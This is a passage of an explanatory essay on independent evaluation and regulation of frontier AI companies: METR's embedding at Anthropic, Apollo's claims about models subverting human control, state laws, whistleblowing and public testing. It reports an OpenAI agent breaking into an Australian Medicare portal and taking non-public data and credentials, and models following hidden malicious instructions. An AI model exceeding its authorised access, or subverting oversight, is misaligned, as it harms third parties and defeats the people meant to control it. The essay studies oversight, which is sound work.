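Gyges has three further objections. METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts tokens, which are worth money. It has also received $10 million through a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Coefficient Giving, whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, funded that programme. Gyges suspects that somebody always intended this money for METR but admits to having no proof. METR does not depend on that grant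 alone, as it reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

These facts give METR several reasons to go easy on Anthropic, but they don't show that it does. METR said publicly in May that the evidence in an Anthropic risk report was inadequate, and in November that Anthropic had probably described the pace of its research too favourably. But nobody knows what an evaluator with fewer ties to Anthropic would have written. Leniency is hard to detect in a published report because readers see only the criticisms the evaluator chose to make.

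The bank study suggests a way to find out. A company could give two separate teams the same access and the same question, and let each publish before seeing the other's answer. OpenAI has invited four assessors, but they will mostly study different things, so if one report is harsher than another, that may only be because they looked at different parts of the company.

A team of six also can't watch a company of thousands, but it can check a sample, which works well if the team picks the sample itself. Suppose staff raise 400 safety concerns in a year and managers wrongly close 20 of them. A team that reads 50 randomly chosen files has about a 93% chance of finding at least one bad case. If managers choose the 50 files, the chance could be zero. Having few people therefore limits an evaluator less than having to accept someone else's selection.

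Gyges's point about who can end the arrangement is harder to answer. METR's access depends on Anthropic's consent, and METR's staff know it. Throwing METR out would hurt Anthropic, because the public knows METR is there and would ask why it had left. Letting a fixed-term agreement lapse would hurt much less, and a company can explain a lapse by saying the pilot is over.

### What evaluators should be able to ask for

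The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets five conditions. Evaluators should be independent and control their own text. Companies should bring in several organisations and let them say where they disagree. Evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms, with redactions only for critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property. They should be protected from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding. They should have access equivalent to that of the company's highly privileged employees.

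The letter appeared on September 18. Transluce's chief executive, chief scientist and head of governance all signed it in a personal capacity, and two months later Transluce accepted terms at OpenAI that fall short of the letter's condition on access. This shows that OpenAI has the stronger bargaining position. It doesn't make Transluce hypocritical, since limited access may be better than none and Transluce was open about the limits. Evaluators also benefit professionally from wider access, so the case for the conditions has to rest on the arguments for them, not just on who signed.

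The conditions allow companies to pay evaluators if the payment doesn't depend on the findings and the evaluator has no other significant business with the company. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators, and *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. A fixed fee removes the direct reward for favorable findings, but an evaluator who wants another contract still has a reason to be lenient, as the auditors in Gujarat did.

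Access has to produce something that other people can use, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests. An evaluator could have access to every document in the company for a year and still publish only its impressions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports a related comment by Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

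Cotra argues that outside investigators should publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as they can. Readers would still have to trust the investigators' honesty, but not their judgement on every difficult scientific question. She expects that companies would also learn in detail how their competitors handle safety problems. Scientists outside the industry, who gain much less from rapid progress, could help set standards, and other people could tell good evaluators from overly friendly ones. She accepts that evaluators can't publish everything. METR's own investigation of the Hugging Face break-in explained its methods but did not include its prompts or code.

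Cotra's first benefit conflicts with Anthropic's reason for its redactions, because competitors who learn about safety from a report may also learn how to work faster. The conflict is mild when the report describes a failed safety monitor, since other companies can learn from the failure without gaining much speed, but it is severe when the report describes research acceleration. An evaluator could sometimes publish the size of an effect and withhold the method, for example by reporting that AI agents completed a third of the experiments of a certain kind without help. Competitors would still learn from that figure that agents can do such work.

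Apollo's assessment at OpenAI is more structured than the open-ended investigations Cotra favours. Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert human control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that people could detect the reasoning behind it. Definite claims are useful because evidence can refute them. For example, one clear attempt at subversion in the company's logs would refute the third claim. The second is harder to settle because someone has to decide which tests count as strong.

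Agreeing on claims in advance also limits what evaluators look for. An evaluator who checked only Boeing's claims about MCAS might have confirmed that it was part of the speed trim system and never asked how pilots reacted when it failed. Checking claims therefore works best when evaluators also have some time to investigate whatever looks odd.

Neither approach gives outsiders a way to repeat the work. In Gujarat, engineers could go back to a factory and measure the smoke again. Checking METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace would require Anthropic to let a second team in.

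## Compulsory disclosure, whistleblowers and public expertise

METR is inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. Governments can get information without an invitation by requiring companies to report it, protecting employees who reveal what a company has kept quiet, and hiring their own experts to test AI systems.

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked a group of academics how the state should govern AI. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies would publish information about their systems and others would independently check the companies' safety claims. The state laws that followed cover publishing much more thoroughly than checking.

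### Who writes the reports

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act will take effect in January 2027. After amendments in March 2026, it requires the same safety plans and model reports as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares all three.

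| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Developer writes and publishes it, and must follow it | Same | Developer writes it and sends it to the EU's AI Office |
| Report on a new model | Developer publishes summaries of its own risk assessments | Same | Developer sends the AI Office a detailed report |
| Models used only internally | Developer sends the state confidential summaries of its risk assessments, normally every three months | Same | Mainly the general safety plan |
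| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same emergencies | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside evaluation | Developer states how far outsiders took part | Same | Developer must use independent evaluators, with exceptions |
| Register of developers | None | Developer files a statement every two years | None |

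The developer writes all of these documents. In California and New York, a developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. The EU code is stricter, but it exempts models that are at least as safe as one the developer has already assessed, and developers that looked for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one.

SB 53 does ban "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, which could cover some framing. For example, the developer whose model completed 35% of hacking tasks with one try and 60% with five might break this rule by publishing only the first figure, even though that figure is true. But the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and the state would first have to learn about the second figure. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) points out that the law lacks a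 systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement therefore depends on news reports, tips from employees and the attorney general's suspicions. New York may be able to go further, since its Department of Financial Services has broad powers to make and enforce rules, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

SB 53 handles redactions better. A developer may remove trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but it must keep the original for five years and, where possible, describe the kind of information it removed and why. Readers then know that something is missing, and an investigator may be able to read it later. The public learns much less about incidents. CalMatters (2025) reports that nobody can obtain incident reports through a public-records request. The state will publish only an annual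 summary that doesn't name the companies, and the first is due on January 1, 2027.

### Systems the regulator has never heard of

A regulator normally decides whether an activity falls under the law, then demands records, then judges whether the company has complied. Kwon and Casper argue that this order fails for a system that only the developer's own staff use. To decide whether the law applies, the regulator needs to know how much computing power went into the system and what the system does. Only the company knows this, and the regulator can't demand the information until it has decided that the law applies.

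The public learns about a released model from customers' complaints, researchers' tests and journalists' reporting. It has none of these sources for a model used only inside the company, even though such a model may be more capable, have fewer safeguards and be able to change the company's own code.

Kwon and Casper's clearest example is a US bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), but officials would have to know which developers to ask. The bill's main sanction is a ban on releasing the model, which wouldn't deter a company that never planned to release it.

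The argument for a register is weaker for companies than for systems, because regulators already know that OpenAI exists. But New York's register won't show which internal models OpenAI has, and a regulator can hardly request test results for a model it doesn't know about.

It would help if a regulator required every large developer to list all the models above a certain size that its staff use, and what each can access. The list would work like the registration of drug trials. A developer that left out a model would be making a false statement rather than just failing to mention it, though someone would still have to discover the missing model.

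Internal models also keep changing, and both state laws let the developer decide when a model has changed enough to need a new disclosure. If a developer counts a gain of five percentage points on a hacking test as substantial, ten updates of three points each could take the score from 35% to 65% without a new disclosure. If the developer had to compare each version with the last one it reported, the second update would require one.

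### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was using the model only internally, without the full safeguards of its public products. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and messages released to parliament:

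- **June 19:** The agent, which had a research task about medical spending, got into the portal and retrieved non-public data.
- **August 12:** By this date, OpenAI's security staff had recorded the breach while reviewing old training and evaluation runs.
- **September 10:** OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public.
- **September 11:** Services Australia's staff noticed the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
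- **September 19:** The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach.

OpenAI took 54 days to record the breach and another 29 to report it. A 15-day deadline would have brought the report forward by two weeks, and a 72-hour deadline by almost four weeks. Neither would have shortened the first 54 days, because both deadlines run from when the company discovers the incident. A company with poor monitoring can therefore report an incident months after it happened and still meet the deadline.

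SB 53 would probably not have required a report. It covers incidents that involve death or injury, a catastrophe with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes such a catastrophe more likely. Any report would also have gone to California, not Australia. The EU code comes closer to requiring one because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches, even by unreleased models, but the company would have been the first to judge whether this breach was serious.

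OpenAI said it had waited because it wanted to give the government a full account. Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that the company now accepts it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The wait still did not produce a full account. The September 10 email reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys, but OpenAI's public statement of September 28 listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved (quoted in Gibson, 2026, *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*).

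The email may have been accurate about what OpenAI had found by then, and it disclosed that the model had read internal files and written a test file. But it described the matter as a "security vulnerability" that a model had identified, which sounds more like a tip from a helpful researcher than an admission of a break-in. The message also arrived in an inbox for such tips, so it is not surprising that nobody treated it as urgent.

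In October OpenAI's chief strategy officer told a parliamentary committee that the company's response had not been good enough. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), he agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. This is the gap Kwon and Casper describe, since Australian officials couldn't have requested records of an agent they had never heard of. At the same hearing, Anthropic said it had looked for unauthorised access by its own models to Australian government systems and found none, but the committee had no obvious way to check this.

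Australia is considering compulsory reporting of such incidents, and both companies said they would welcome it.

### What the law protects when an employee speaks

Employees know things about internal systems that regulators don't. SB 53 protects some of them from retaliation, but Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a "covered employee" narrowly, as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices a problem while working on something else may not qualify.

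To be protected, the employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, her own manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and update the employee monthly on their investigation. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protections in New York's law. In the EU, general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

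The number of people covered can matter a lot. Suppose 200 employees know that a company has hidden a dangerous test result, and each has an independent 1% chance of telling the authorities. The chance that at least one does is 87%. If only the 15 covered employees would dare to, the chance falls to 14%. Real decisions aren't independent, because colleagues influence each other. The Boeing employees who knew about the ten-second simulator result all seem to have kept quiet.

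At the start of October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers. The company accused them of passing confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation, according to Sinkewicz's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) includes both sides' accounts.

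OpenAI said an investigation had found the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information." The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It gave no further details.

The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was being fired for how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was part of his job. According to the letter, Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, and had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests. The researchers feared the dismissals had made other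 staff less willing to speak freely.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI holds the messages and the results of its investigation. A company has a legitimate interest in controlling what its staff give an evaluator, particularly one that also works with a competitor. But even if the researchers did nothing wrong, SB 53 might not have protected them. They may well have been covered employees, but METR is neither a public authority nor part of OpenAI's management.

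The law therefore gives the least protection to the conversations that embedded evaluators most need. An employee who talks to an evaluator about an odd test result may not know whether it points to a catastrophe or a broken law. If she is unsure whether the conversation is allowed, her safest choice is to say nothing. A company could reduce this problem by stating in writing what staff may tell an evaluator and letting the evaluator publish those terms.

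### Governments that can check for themselves

Services Australia's specialists confirmed the vulnerability within about a day of starting to examine OpenAI's email properly. They could do so because the server was theirs, but they still had to ask OpenAI what the agent had been trying to do.

The US Congress once had its own technical specialists at the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it created in 1972. The office had about 140 staff and produced some 750 reports. In 1984 the physicist Ashton Carter, who later became defence secretary, wrote a paper for the OTA on the Reagan administration's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles from space. Using classified information, he concluded that the prospect of a near-perfect defence was too remote to be a basis for policy. Defence officials wanted the paper withdrawn, but the OTA refused after outside experts reviewed the work. Without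 the OTA, members of Congress would have had to rely much more on the people running the programme.

Congress stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995, when the office's budget was about $22 million a year. Critics had called it slow and thought other bodies could do the work. The complaint about speed was reasonable. A study could take more than a year, and an AI model may be obsolete by then. The Government Accountability Office has since taken over part of the OTA's role.

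In 1994 the Clinton administration estimated that its health plan would reduce the federal deficit by nearly $60 billion over its first six years. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the plan would increase the deficit by more than $70 billion. Congress could debate the difference because it had a second set of calculations.

These are famous successes, so they are weak evidence of how often in-house analysts change a decision. The finding that state legislators with fewer staff relied more on model bills is more systematic evidence, though it is only a correlation.

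Governments now have specialists who can test AI models, but these specialists often depend on developers for access. For this reason, the UK's AI Security Institute had to leave two OpenAI models out of part of its study of cheating.

Openly available models are easier to test. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights, so it didn't need the company's help. It found them much more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in a task. The center wasn't a disinterested tester, since its parent, the Commerce Department, presented the results as a victory for American AI. But other researchers can download the same weights and repeat such tests.

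A public tester needs a legal right of access to evaluate closed models. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models itself and request access to them, including their source code. The United States has no such law, although several proposals would create one. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) in the AI news publication Transformer. It is still a discussion draft, with one Republican supporter, and most of its provisions would start only after 18 months. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would also set up evaluations. None of the three had become law by early December.

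Evaluators with a right to be on site at a company could ask staff what was running that week, without needing to know the name of any model. The company couldn't remove them by letting an agreement lapse. But a check before release would do little about an agent that breaks into a health portal during training.

### The costs of making companies disclose

A duty to disclose can overwhelm an agency with information, which Wagner calls information capture. In the week before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said it was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data for possible incidents involving its agents, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. At that rate, six weeks of review would cost about as much as the OTA did in a year. OpenAI was also using its own models to help with the search, so its knowledge of what its agents had done depended partly on other AI systems. An agency that demanded all the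 data would probably also need AI models to search it.

California avoids flooding its officials by asking for very little. An incident report needs only a date, the reasons the incident qualifies, an indication of whether it involved internal use, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. A short statement leaves more room for omission, so officials would need the power to request the underlying records and enough expertise to know which ones to request.

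Secrecy can also protect people. If OpenAI had published the flaw in the Medicare portal before Services Australia fixed it, criminals could have used it. That is a good reason to delay telling the public, but not to delay telling the agency that runs the portal. A stronger objection is that governments might not keep the information secure. A regulator that collected model weights and security plans from every developer would be a very attractive target for attackers, and the Medicare breach gives reason to doubt the security of government servers. Governments could reduce this risk by having inspectors read sensitive records on the company's premises without taking copies, or by requiring companies to preserve records without handing them over.

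The objection about staff is harder to answer because people who understand advanced AI have often worked for the companies that build it, and many could earn far more by going back. Evidence from other agencies is mixed. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann, 2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (Ed deHaan and colleagues, 2015) found that lawyers at the US financial regulator who later joined private firms had generally been tougher in their cases, perhaps because this showed their skill. It also found signs of leniency among those who went to firms in Washington.

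The difference may lie in what future employers can see and want. A firm that wants patents benefits directly from a generous examiner, while a law firm may prefer to hire a formidable opponent. An AI company could want either a friendly evaluator or a very good one. A public body could limit the danger by making its evaluators wait before joining a company they have assessed, though this would make the jobs harder to fill. If it refused to hire anyone from the industry, it might have too few people who could understand a company's records and would have to ask the company to explain them.
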